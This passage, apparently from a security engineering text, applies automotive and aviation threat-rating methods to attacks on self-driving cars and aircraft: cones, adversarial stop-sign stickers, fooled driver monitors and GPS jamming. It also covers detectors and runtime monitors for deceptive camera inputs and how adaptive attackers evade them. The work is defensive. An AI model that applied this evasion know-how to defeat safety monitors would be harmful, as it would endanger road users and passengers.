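Xie and Wang print the same points and thresholds, except that they allow up to three months for 4 points of elapsed time, which is probably a misprint. EVITA, an older European method with the same factors, also sets the limit for 4 points at one month, according to Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*. But EVITA gives 10 points for six months, while ISO/SAE 21434 gives 17. Under the newer scale, an attack that takes five weeks scores 13 points more than one that takes four, which can move its feasibility rating from high to low.

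None of the factors in the table measures intention, although Benyahya and colleagues write that this approach considers attackers' intentions as well as their capabilities. Time, expertise, knowledge and equipment describe capability, and the window of opportunity describes access. Two people with the same skills and access get the same score, even if one of them would never carry out the attack.

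### Rating a traffic cone

Suppose somebody stops a robotaxi by putting a traffic cone in front of it. The asset is the car's ability to drive, and the property at stake is availability. The attack takes less than a day (0 points) and requires no expertise (0), no secret information (0) and only standard equipment (0). The attacker has to be near a car at the right moment, which is easy (1). The total is 1, so the feasibility is high.

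The impact is harder to rate. Under the operational criteria, partial degradation of a vehicle function is moderate and loss of a core function is severe. The car drives normally as soon as somebody removes the cone, which suggests a moderate impact and a risk value of 3. Another team could reasonably argue that the car has lost its core function, driving, which would make the impact severe and the risk value 5.

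The attacker's purpose matters here too, although the method never mentions it. A prankster with a cone delays the passengers, but somebody who uses the same cone to trap and attack them could kill one, so the safety impact becomes severe. A team will probably think of this if it has read about the attacks on occupied robotaxis in San Francisco, but may not if it pictures only a prank.

A team might also leave the cone out of the assessment, deciding that it isn't a cybersecurity problem because it corrupts no data and the software does what its designers intended. Benyahya and colleagues distinguish TARA, which covers intended harm, from the safety analysis under ISO 26262, which covers accidents and faults. A deliberate act that exploits correct behaviour clearly belongs to neither.

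### Rating a tailored sign for different attackers

Suppose an attacker uses the weights of a car's perception model to design a sticker that hides a stop sign from that car. A collision could kill someone, so the impact is severe.

An outsider would first have to obtain the weights, then calculate a pattern and test it. Six months seems a fair estimate for this work (17 points), which requires an expert (6) and strictly confidential information (11). Anybody can get to a road sign (1), and a graphics card and a colour printer are standard equipment (0). The total is 35, which makes the feasibility very low and the risk value 2.

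An engineer who works on the model already has the weights and could perhaps finish in a month. A third attacker might need no expertise, because someone else has published a pattern that works on this car. The table compares these attackers with the person who has a cone.

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Feasibility | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
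| Passer-by with a cone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High | 3 |
| Outsider who has to steal the model | 17 | 6 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 35 | Very low | 2 |
| Engineer who works on the model | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High | 5 |
| Stranger who prints a published pattern | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | High | 5 |

The sticker is either less urgent than the cone or much more urgent, depending on which attacker the team assumes. The engineer's score also depends on how the team reads the knowledge factor. I gave the engineer 0 points for knowledge because he or she already has the information. But the levels describe how secret the information is, and the weights are just as secret when an employee misuses them. If the team gives 11 points instead, the engineer's total is 22, the feasibility is low and the risk is 3.

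The stranger's row assumes a pattern that works, and most of the stickers that Wang and colleagues tried on commercial cars did not.

 Someone who has to try several patterns, or several makes of car, needs more time and probably more skill.

Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity in an attack that researchers have carried out on real car computers. An electromagnetic pulse disturbs the computer while it checks whether new software is genuine, so that it accepts software it should reject. The attack scores 27 for the first person to develop it, 11 for an owner who follows a published procedure, 15 for a workshop employee and 21 for a stranger with brief access to the car. Each score falls into a different one of the four feasibility ratings, so with a major impact the risk value ranges from 1 to 4, although the computer's protection is the same in every case.

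They recommend rating such an attack as if the attacker copies a known method and has the widest access that anyone able to cause the damage might have. Cars often stay in service for well over a decade, so copiers have plenty of time. This advice suggests a risk value of 5 for the sticker.

Changing the rating method can affect the result as much as changing the attacker. In *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*, Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) rated published attacks on vehicle cameras with a modified version of the scale. They left out elapsed time, which they considered a poor fit for these attacks, but kept the thresholds. Most attacks that required full knowledge of the model came out as low risk, while several that required none came out as high, including one that blinds the camera with an ordinary light. Under the same modification, the outsider's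 sticker loses its 17 points for time and scores 18 instead of 35, which raises its feasibility to medium and its risk value from 2 to 4.

The rule about taking the highest rating may mean that the sticker's rating doesn't matter anyway. A bag over the stop sign leads to the same damage as the sticker and scores 1 point, so the threat scenario "the car misses a stop sign" has high feasibility and a risk value of 5 whoever makes the sticker. Breier and Hou say that one path dominates another if it is no harder on any of the five factors and causes at least as much damage, so the bag dominates the sticker. The sticker needs its own rating only if it can do something the bag can't, such as singling out one company's cars.

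### Methods that mention motive

Other methods pay more attention to what attackers want, but few of them turn it into a number.

EVITA starts with attackers' goals. Abouelnaga and Jakobs list harming a driver, gaining a reputation as a hacker, making money, getting through traffic faster, learning a manufacturer's secrets, damaging the economy and mass terrorism. Starting with goals helps a team think of attacks it would otherwise miss, such as manipulating a speed limit to get another driver fined, with no intention of causing a crash. But EVITA rates how likely an attack is to succeed using the same five factors as ISO/SAE 21434, which don't include the attacker's goal.

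The five factors come from the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. Its evaluation manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), treats motivation as part of an attacker's potential. Motivation can indicate how likely an attack is, how much the asset is worth and how much effort the attacker will make. But the manual gives motivation no points, on the grounds that it is hard to derive a probability from it except in extreme cases.

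*Method and pro forma for Threat, Vulnerability, Risk Analysis (TVRA)* (2017), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, scores the five factors and adds intensity, roughly the number of instances of the attack that happen at once. An earlier edition, ETSI (2011), has an annex on the role of motivation, but it is "informative", so an assessor can follow the standard without using it.

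A German preliminary standard for railways comes closer to the expected-gain formula, because it allows for the risk of discovery. As *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) explains, the assessor first rates the attack by the resources and knowledge it requires, with higher numbers for easier attacks, then subtracts one point if the attacker has to be on site. The rating for breaking into a computer centre, for example, drops from 4 to 3. By this reasoning, a sticker on a road sign should also lose a point, since somebody could see the attacker putting it up. The deduction accounts for part of what an attacker might lose, but the method leaves out any potential gain.

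### Owners who reprogram their own engines

The simplest of the three methods in the annex of ISO/SAE 21434 uses only the attacker's distance from the target. It rates an attack over a network as high, one from nearby (over Bluetooth, say) as medium, one that needs local access as low, and one that needs physical access as very low. Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues (2023) object in *PSP Framework* that this ranking is backwards for engine computers. Owners often reprogram these computers to gain power or switch off emission controls, and they have physical access and as much time as they like, whereas remote attacks on engine computers are difficult and rare.

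The remaining method in the annex has the same problem. It borrows a formula from CVSS, a scoring system for software flaws:

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*,

where *V* stands for the attacker's distance, *C* for the complexity of the attack, *P* for the privileges it needs and *U* for whether a user has to do something. Physical access makes *V* equal to 0.20. Even if the other three have their highest values (0.77, 0.85 and 0.85), *E* is only 0.91, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. So no physical attack can ever receive a better rating, however easy it is.

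It is also unclear how to classify a sticker on a road sign under these two methods, since the attacker touches the sign but never the car. Breier and Hou exclude sensor deception from their reference scores and say it needs a separate interpretation.

The five-factor method works much better for attacks by owners. Fooling Tesla's cabin camera with a plastic head takes no time, skill, secret information or special equipment, and the owner has unlimited access, so the attack scores 0. That makes its feasibility high, and because a crash could kill, the risk value is 5. A team can reach this result without asking why anyone would buy a plastic head, as long as it includes the owner among the attackers. A driver who defeats a speed limiter or a safety monitor endangers other people too, but Breier and Hou note that teams easily overlook owners, because the standard is about harm to road users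 and an owner doesn't seem to threaten them.

### What the PSP framework measures

Oberti and colleagues propose to correct the ratings with evidence of what owners want. Their framework, PSP, searches Twitter for posts about tampering, beginning with hashtags such as #dpfdelete (removing a diesel particulate filter), and scores each kind of tampering by how many people see and respond to the posts. The scores then adjust the ratings in the distance table. Physical attacks on engine computers became the highest rated for feasibility when the team used all the posts, but attacks through the diagnostic socket in the cabin did when it used only recent ones.

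The framework also estimates whether selling a way to tamper would be profitable. The size of the market is

market value = number of potential attackers × price they would pay,

and the number of units that sellers have to sell between them to recover their costs is

break-even units = fixed cost × number of competing attackers ÷ (price − unit cost).

The "competing attackers" are rival sellers. Each pays the fixed cost of developing the product, so the more rivals there are, the more sales they need in total.

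Suppose, using invented figures, that 2,000 drivers would each pay $30 for a plastic head, making the market worth $60,000. If four sellers each spend $2,000 on development and each head costs $5 to make, they break even at 2,000 × 4 ÷ (30 − 5) = 320 heads, or 80 each. With 2,000 buyers, the defender should expect heads to stay on sale.

A manufacturer can also use the formula in reverse to find the development cost above which selling is no longer profitable. With 2,000 buyers, that cost is 2,000 × $25 ÷ 4 = $12,500 per seller. If a monitor costs more than this to fool, the sellers should go out of business unless they can raise the price.

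Oberti and colleagues do this for devices that disable the particulate filters of excavators in Europe. They estimate 1,406 potential attackers and a price of €360, which gives a market of €506,160 a year. With a margin of €310 and three competitors, the limit is about €145,000. They advise the manufacturer to design a filter system that can withstand an attacker who invests that much.

This target is probably too low. It is based on one year's buyers, but a seller develops the device once and may sell it for several years. Over three years, the same reasoning would justify about €436,000. The price should also be the most an owner would pay, but €360 is the average price of devices on sale, and some buyers would presumably pay more.

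The social-media data have a different weakness in that they cover only what people post about. Owners who remove a filter often post about it, but a bribed employee does not. Oberti and colleagues therefore adjust the ratings only for tampering that the owner approves of, and keep the standard's values for thieves and other outsiders. Even among owners, the posts show only what people already discuss, so a manufacturer designing a new kind of driver monitor won't find any hashtags about fooling it.

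Somebody could also corrupt the data on purpose. A seller of one device might post thousands of messages about another, hoping manufacturers would spend money on the wrong part. Oberti and colleagues acknowledge this risk and plan to filter out fake posts. Sales listings and the workshops' own records would be harder to fake, although the people who have those records may not want to share them.

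The market formula gives zero for an attack that nobody would pay for. This is useful for ruling out a trade in doctored stop signs, but the risk is not zero, because someone with a grudge can still make a single sticker at a loss.

### Security in aircraft certification

Aviation authorities in Europe and the United States recognise two security documents that American and European standards bodies publish jointly, each with an American and a European number. DO-326A/ED-202A describes the process for handling security when a manufacturer seeks approval for an aircraft, and DO-356A/ED-203A describes methods for carrying out that process. Since 2021 the European certification rules for large aeroplanes have required protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could endanger the aircraft.

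This phrase covers malware and forged data, but not physical attacks or electromagnetic jamming. GPS spoofing should therefore count, but GPS jamming should not, though other rules deal with the loss of a navigation signal from any cause. The definition would also exclude the Miami mechanic who disabled an air data module by hand, even though his intention to interfere with an aircraft was the clearest of anyone's in this reference.

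The manufacturer takes the severity of an attack from the aircraft's safety assessment, which rates effects from none to catastrophic, because a wrong altitude is equally dangerous whether a fault or an attacker caused it. For ordinary failures, engineers can try to show that a catastrophic one will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. They can't estimate the probability of an attack this way, because the attacker chooses the moment and can try again the next day. They have to judge how difficult the attack would be and how well the aircraft's protection would hold.

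To account for attackers, the process relies on a description of the people, organisations and systems that may connect to the aircraft. As in a TARA, access matters most. A manufacturer can trust an airline's maintenance staff more than a passenger using the cabin Wi-Fi, if it states that assumption. The word "intentional" already implies that somebody wants to interfere, so the manufacturer does not have to say why.

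Rules for machine learning are less settled. In a 2024 concept paper, EASA advised developers to identify the security risks that machine learning adds, reduce them and check that the measures work. In November 2025 it proposed specifications meant to turn such guidance into something manufacturers can use for certification. The European Union's AI Act lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk systems should resist. Most of the Act does not apply directly to certified aircraft and cars, but legislators must take these requirements into account when they write new rules for either.

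Deceiving a camera does not fit the older definition very well, because a printed patch that hides an aircraft from it could count as either forged data or a physical attack. Ghazanfari and colleagues include such patches among the threats to air taxis, and suggest comparing the camera's picture with lidar as one defence.

The patch that Ghazanfari and colleagues describe is a physical object with no connection to the aircraft, but its only effect is to put false information into the software. The same is true of lights arranged to look like a runway. A manufacturer could argue that both are physical attacks and leave them out. It would be safer for EASA to define the threat by its effect on the model, whether the deception arrives by radio or through a camera.

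### Whether the score should include motive

The best reason to leave motive out is that teams are bad at guessing it. Investigators spent months on the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, with far more evidence than a design team has, and still could not say whether the hackers wanted money. The other factors are uncertain too. Breier and Hou cite industry critics who found that the five-factor method gives inconsistent results, partly because analysts interpret the window of opportunity so differently. Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022), in *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, want different experts to arrive at the same list of threats. Adding a sixth factor that is mostly guesswork would make it harder for experts to agree.

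Motives can also change much faster than vehicles. A strike, a layoff or a war may give somebody a reason to attack within a week, while a manufacturer might need years to replace a weak component in cars it has already sold. If the design team had lowered the score because nobody seemed interested in attacking, the weakness would still be there when somebody had a motive.

But a score that leaves out motive is little help in deciding which attack to address first. The plastic head, the engineer's sticker and the bag over the stop sign all receive a 5. Online shops already sell the head to Tesla owners for $10 to $40, while no engineer is known to have deceived the public's cars with a sticker. A company that can afford to address only one of these attacks this year should consider that difference, but the standard has no place to record it.

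Motive also affects the score, even if the team doesn't intend it to. The team has to decide whether to rate the sticker for an outsider or an engineer, and the choice moves the risk value from 2 to 5. A team that finds a disloyal engineer implausible will probably choose the outsider, without recording that it made a judgement about motive. Benyahya and colleagues suggest making such judgements visible by adding an index from 0 to 1 to each result, based on how certain the experts are, whether they are impartial, whether they used measurable tools and whether another group has reviewed their work.

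It seems better to keep motive out of the feasibility score and record it next to the score, along with the attacker the team assumed. The team can then use motive to decide which of several equal risks to deal with first, but not to lower a risk from 5 to 2. An entry such as "risk 2, for an outsider without the model's weights" is also easier to correct than a bare 2, because if an employee leaves with the weights, readers can see that the number no longer applies.

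## Choosing defences by motive and revising the threat model

A manufacturer that has recorded an assumed attacker and motive next to each risk can use them to choose a defence. In the earlier formula, an attack is worth *p*·*G* − *C* − *q*·*L* to the attacker. A defence can lower the chance of success (*p*) or the gain (*G*), or raise the cost (*C*) or the chance of capture (*q*). Courts and legislators mostly determine the loss after capture (*L*).

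Some of these changes are more effective than others. The invented car thief expected to make $2,000 per attempt. Halving the thief's chance of success, halving the value of the stolen car or doubling the chance of arrest would each turn that into an expected loss of $500. Doubling the cost of the thief's tools and time would still leave an expected profit of $1,500.

### Matching the defence to the attacker

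Independent sensors make an attack less likely to succeed. So does a runtime monitor, software that checks a model's inputs or outputs while the model is in use. A safe fallback, limits on remote commands and quick recovery reduce what the attacker gains. The table shows where each approach is likely to work.

| Attacker | Lower the chance of success | Lower the gain | Raise the cost | Raise the chance of capture |
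|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves and extortionists | Better keys and help-desk checks | Backups that make paying unnecessary | Works if other targets are cheaper | Works if police follow up |
| Rival companies | Control access to files | Show quickly how the car behaves without the trick | Weak: they have money | Strong: exposure could ruin them |
| Insiders | Require two people to approve an update | Limit what one login can change | Secrecy fails: they already have access | Logs help, but not against someone acting in anger |
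| States that jam | Navigation that doesn't need GPS | Fails if the target is a drone | Weak | Fails: police can't arrest a foreign military |
| States with hidden access | Inspect updates | Vehicles that run without a connection | Weak | Fails in a war |
| Vandals and pranksters | Fails for cones: the car should stop | Free the car quickly and respond dully | Weak: eggs are cheap | Works if prosecutors will act |
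| Terrorists | Barriers, and cars that reject dangerous commands | Limit how many cars one command can reach | Works against a fleet takeover, not a van attack | Fails if they expect to die |
| Owners who fool their own cars | A monitor that checks whose face it detects | Fewer needless warnings | Works if devices become too expensive | Weak, though the car can withdraw the feature |

A defence against one attacker can help another attacker. Strict limits on remote commands reduce what a terrorist could do with a stolen login, but they also stop remote staff from driving passengers away from a violent stranger. The operator has to decide which commands staff need in an emergency and make the car check that each command is safe.

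### Detecting deceptive camera inputs

Defenders should test a detector of deceptive images against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and designs the attack to get around it. *AD²* cites a 2017 paper in which Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods.

Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared the answers of two models that receive the same picture. One draws boxes around objects and the other traces their outlines. Let *a* be the share of the first model's objects that the second also finds, in the same place and with the same label, and let *b* be the same share for the second model. The consistency score is

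2*ab* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

If one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight, and six of them match, *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. A low score suggests that somebody has altered the picture.

The researchers, from the chipmaker Qualcomm, altered 1,000 street images to mislead one model at a time and tried 30 pairs of models. With the best pairs, a randomly chosen altered image had a lower score than a randomly chosen clean one 99.9% of the time. Surprisingly, the models in each of these pairs had similar designs. An attack on one model also disturbed the other, but in a different way, so the two models disagreed more.

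Chen and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that misled both models and pushed them to agree. The figure fell to 95%, which is still good, but it doesn't measure false alarms, which could be a serious problem. At a hypothetical rate of one false alarm per 1,000 clean frames, a car checking 20 frames a second would have 72 false alarms an hour. Most of the tests also used digital changes to the whole image, which an attacker at the roadside can't make.

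*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps changing the model instead. It uses random numbers to generate ten variants of a detector for each frame, and each variant shuffles the picture's pixels differently. A patch that hides a stop sign from one variant probably won't hide it from all ten. Running ten variants is slow, at 5.4 frames a second on the test computer. Another mode needs less computation because it runs the ordinary detector and starts the variants only when a tracked object suddenly disappears for three frames.

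Researchers tested the defence by putting a printed patch on a real stop sign and driving a camera towards it. Without the defence, the patch had no effect from more than 12 metres away but hid the sign in every frame between 8 and 4 metres. With the defence, the patch succeeded in an average of 2.5% of frames, or 5.8% in the mode that uses less computation. The defence did less well in a third party's test with a different camera on a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, where one patch succeeded in 76% of frames without the defence and 31% to 35% with it. However, a car can miss the sign in some frames and still stop, and in a simulator the defended car missed no stop signs at speeds up to 35 km/h.

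Wu and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew everything about the defence except the random numbers. On digitally altered images, the attack's success rate rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. Keeping the random numbers secret can work against an insider, because an engineer can't leak numbers that the car hasn't generated yet, but it wouldn't stop an engineer who could remove the defence from the next update.

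*AD²* reports the best score, but on the least demanding test. Its detector compares images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments, and it correctly classified all 4,450 simulated test samples. The researchers had trained it on the same three kinds of attack used in the test, and they assumed that the attacker did not know about it. They argue that an adaptive attacker would need extremely precise sound waves or electromagnetic signals. This is plausible for the two attacks that disturb the camera physically, but not for the third, which adds ghost objects to the digital image. A 95% score against an adaptive attacker would be stronger evidence that the defence works.

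None of these three defences would help if someone put a bag over a stop sign. Two models shown the bag will agree that there is no sign, and so will ten variants of one model. The car would need a source of information that doesn't depend on the camera, such as a map that records the sign. Wu and colleagues also say that their defence doesn't cover fake signs.

### Monitoring a vision-based landing

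*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a learned runway detector. One uses the aircraft's position and angle to reject pictures taken outside the planned approach path. Another rejects pictures whose brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges are unusual compared with the training images. The third checks for values inside the model that did not occur when the model was right.

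The detector made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images, by a strict standard of accuracy in locating the runway. With all three monitors on, undetected errors fell to 10.5% of images. The monitors also rejected 31.1% of all images even though the detector was right about them.

This result is worse than it first appears. The monitors rejected 40.8% of the images, and rejecting that many at random would have cut undetected errors to about 12%. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that the monitors accepted. The last monitor alone would have left this figure at 18.1%, while wrongly rejecting only 6.6% of images. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that the monitors reject too many images for use in a safety-critical system.

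The monitors were tested on fog, blur and noise, but not against an attacker. The brightness and detail monitor rejected every image that looked badly out of focus, but only about 19% of those with a medium level of blur that imitates frosted glass. It might reject a picture full of laser glare. That would protect the aircraft from a false runway position, but the crew would still have to land another way or go around, so an attacker who only wanted to cause disruption would have succeeded. The approach-path monitor may get its position from GPS, so jamming or spoofing could disable or mislead it.

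*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a check that satellite receivers use to find faulty signals. A model predicts where the four corners of the runway are in the picture and how uncertain each prediction is. The software then looks for an aircraft position and orientation that would put all four corners where the model predicted. If none fits well enough, it rejects the prediction.

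The runway's four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves only two spare measurements for detecting an error. Those two were enough when the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the model's predictions, because the altered cases were clearly separate from the normal ones.

Valentin and colleagues explain how the check could fail, though they did not test it against an attacker. If the errors in all the corners are perfectly correlated, the corners can still fit a possible but wrong aircraft position. Lights arranged as a complete runway with the right proportions might have this effect. A pilot's radio guidance or inertial system could expose the error, because neither depends on the camera.

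### How operators respond to nuisance attacks

The man in Denver who traps Waymos with cones and throws eggs at them has had months to adapt. Waymo says it works with local police on such incidents, but this had not stopped him by late November. Police have linked him to a car, but the prospect of being caught is a weak deterrent because prosecutors believed he had caused no damage.

Waymo could make prosecution more likely by recording the cost of each attack, including any damage to paint or sensors. Tangermann reports that the district attorney's office is collecting evidence of possible damage and will work with the city attorney to find a legal way to stop him. In Los Angeles, by contrast, police took less than two days to arrest a man who had allegedly pulled devices off a Waymo's roof, and he faced possible vandalism charges, according to MyNewsLA. The visible damage and a bystander's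 video probably helped.

These cases don't show how well any response works. Tangermann reports that seven of the roughly 30 Denver attacks took place in October, so roughly 23 must have taken place in September and the first weeks of November. If Waymo had introduced a new defence at the start of October, the quieter month might have looked like proof that it worked. An operator could learn more by trying a new response in only some cities and comparing how long cars stay blocked there and elsewhere.

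### What researchers assume and what practitioners report

Choosing a defence also requires a realistic idea of what attackers can reach. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the assumptions in published attacks. The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions, including who could access a system's training data, model and outputs, and how many queries an outsider could make.

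| Subject | Published attacks | Practitioners' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | White-box evasion needs the model and its inputs | 4.1% give outsiders both |
| Evasion without the model | Attacker can submit inputs | Possible in 34.6% of cases |
| Number of queries | 8 of 11 black-box attacks needed 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% set a limit in this range, about 16% allow fewer than 100 and about 16% set no limit |
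| Poisoned training data | 13 of 16 papers alter 10% to 30% of the data | Fewer than 11% take this share of their data from public sources |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes too much in the attacker's favour, although all six kinds of attack they studied are possible in practice. The gap between the number of queries that research assumes and the number that real systems allow is smaller than the table suggests, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on a system that allows a million. Such an attack could therefore work in about 24% of cases rather than 4.8%.

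The survey is only a rough guide to cars. About 9% of participants, around 25 people, worked for carmakers or their suppliers, and the published results don't report their answers separately. An outsider's access to a car also differs from access to an online service. The closest match is probably the systems, reported by 7.4% of participants, that let outsiders submit inputs but not see the outputs, since a stranger can put a sticker on a sign but can't read the model's output. Grosse and colleagues recommend more research on attacks of this kind.

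Participants who knew more about AI security did not give outsiders significantly less access. The researchers suggest that the business model or the application may matter more. If so, training engineers in security may not be enough to change who can query a model.

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recently published survey of only 12 professionals, some of whom were recruited at a 2023 conference. People with a security background were significantly more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning made no significant difference. With so few people and six such comparisons, the security result could easily be chance, but it's still a reason for a company to involve both kinds of specialist when it writes its threat model.

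### When to revise the threat model

Grosse and colleagues recommend monitoring threat models, which can change as companies use AI differently. Different attackers leave evidence in different places, so a company has to watch several sources. Police reports and social media cover vandals, online shops show what owners are buying, and hacking contests give an idea of what exploits cost. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA. Carmakers share information about cyberattacks through the industry group Auto-ISAC. Airlines can compare public interference maps with their own flight recordings, since the maps can miss short incidents.

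Some events can turn a dormant attacker into an active one.

| Event | Who may become active | What has changed | What the defender can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a sticker that works on a car in service | Pranksters and other strangers | The attack now costs almost nothing | Test it and update the model |
| An operator pays a ransom to restart its fleet | Extortionists | Payment seems more likely | Rehearse restarting without paying |
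| A shop sells a device that fools a driver monitor | Owners | The trick no longer takes skill | Buy the device and test it |
| Layoffs or a bitter strike | Insiders | Some employees have a new grievance | Check who can change models and updates |
| War becomes likely | States with hidden access | Waiting is worth less | Disconnect what can run alone |
| The operator removes a sensor or adds a function | Possibly anyone | The system has a new weakness | Repeat the risk assessment |

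A first ransom payment matters mainly for what other criminals infer from it. In the invented sign example, extortion breaks even when the chance of payment reaches 10%. Criminals who know that 20 earlier demands failed would estimate the chance at about 5%, one payment in 21 attempts, and still see the attack as unprofitable, while those who have heard only of the payment would see extortion as a reliable source of income. Operators that refuse to pay can therefore protect each other by publicising their refusals.

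A company can calculate some triggers in advance. With a 2% chance of collecting $50,000, the same extortionist breaks even when the attack costs $1,000. The company could decide now to reassess the attack if the cost of a working sticker, including the trip to the sign, falls below that.

A trigger is useful only if the defender can react before the attacker does. An operator can change its dispatch software within days of a new prank. Replacing a bus's communication system might take a year, so starting when war breaks out would be far too late. Defences against an attacker who may strike without warning have to be in place while that attacker is still dormant.

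An attacker's potential gain can also rise gradually. If Waymo's fleet grows about fivefold by the end of 2027, as planned, an extortionist who considers the company too small a target in 2026 may then decide it is worth attacking.

Defenders who review the threat model yearly would notice a gradual change about six months late on average, compared with about two weeks for a monthly review. A full risk assessment every month would be wasteful, but one person could check the trigger list monthly and call for a reassessment if anything on it has changed. A yearly review of the whole threat model also fits UN Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to report the results of their security monitoring to the approval authority at least once a year.

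The review should also remove defences that are no longer needed. If a company replaces a car lock that thieves were able to open, it can stop paying for the temporary fix. It should record why it lowered the risk rating, so that somebody can reverse the decision if thieves find a way around the new lock.

### Four mistakes and how to recognise them

A team may defend only against invisible changes to an image. A test report reveals this gap if it gives the size of the change to each pixel but includes no covered signs, fallen signs or genuine signs in the wrong place. Chen and colleagues' main experiment limits each pixel to a change of 16 steps out of 255. This limit makes the results easy to compare with other research, but it doesn't apply to a vandal with a can of paint. The team can add a few crude attacks to its tests in an afternoon.

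The mistake of treating an absence of reports as an absence of attacks is harder to notice, because everything seems to be going well. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to estimate how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50 and were too uninformative to use, which suggests that many people didn't know. If a company notices one attack in 20 on average, it has a 36% chance of missing all of the next 20. It can estimate how often it notices attacks by staging harmless ones on a test route, without telling the staff who review the recordings, and counting how many they report. A company whose incident form has no way to record suspected deception should add one first.

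The most likely attacker can differ between functions, so the team can ask of each function who would benefit if it failed and who can reach it. Some threat models instead assume the same attacker, such as a "remote hacker", for every function, which leads to defences against the wrong person. The most likely attacker of a driver monitor, for example, is the driver. Encrypting the link between the cabin camera and the computer may stop a hacker, but it does not stop the driver from putting a plastic head in front of the lens.

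The remaining mistake is to ignore collateral interference. If every scenario starts with somebody who wants to harm the company's vehicles, the threat model probably leaves out the driver who uses a GPS jammer to hide from an employer and the navy that jams signals to protect a ship from drones. Incident data can reveal such cases. When vehicles from several manufacturers lose the same signal in the same place, the cause is unlikely to be an attack on any one manufacturer. The company should then ask local authorities and other operators who was transmitting nearby, and check that its vehicles can cope if they lose the signal again.
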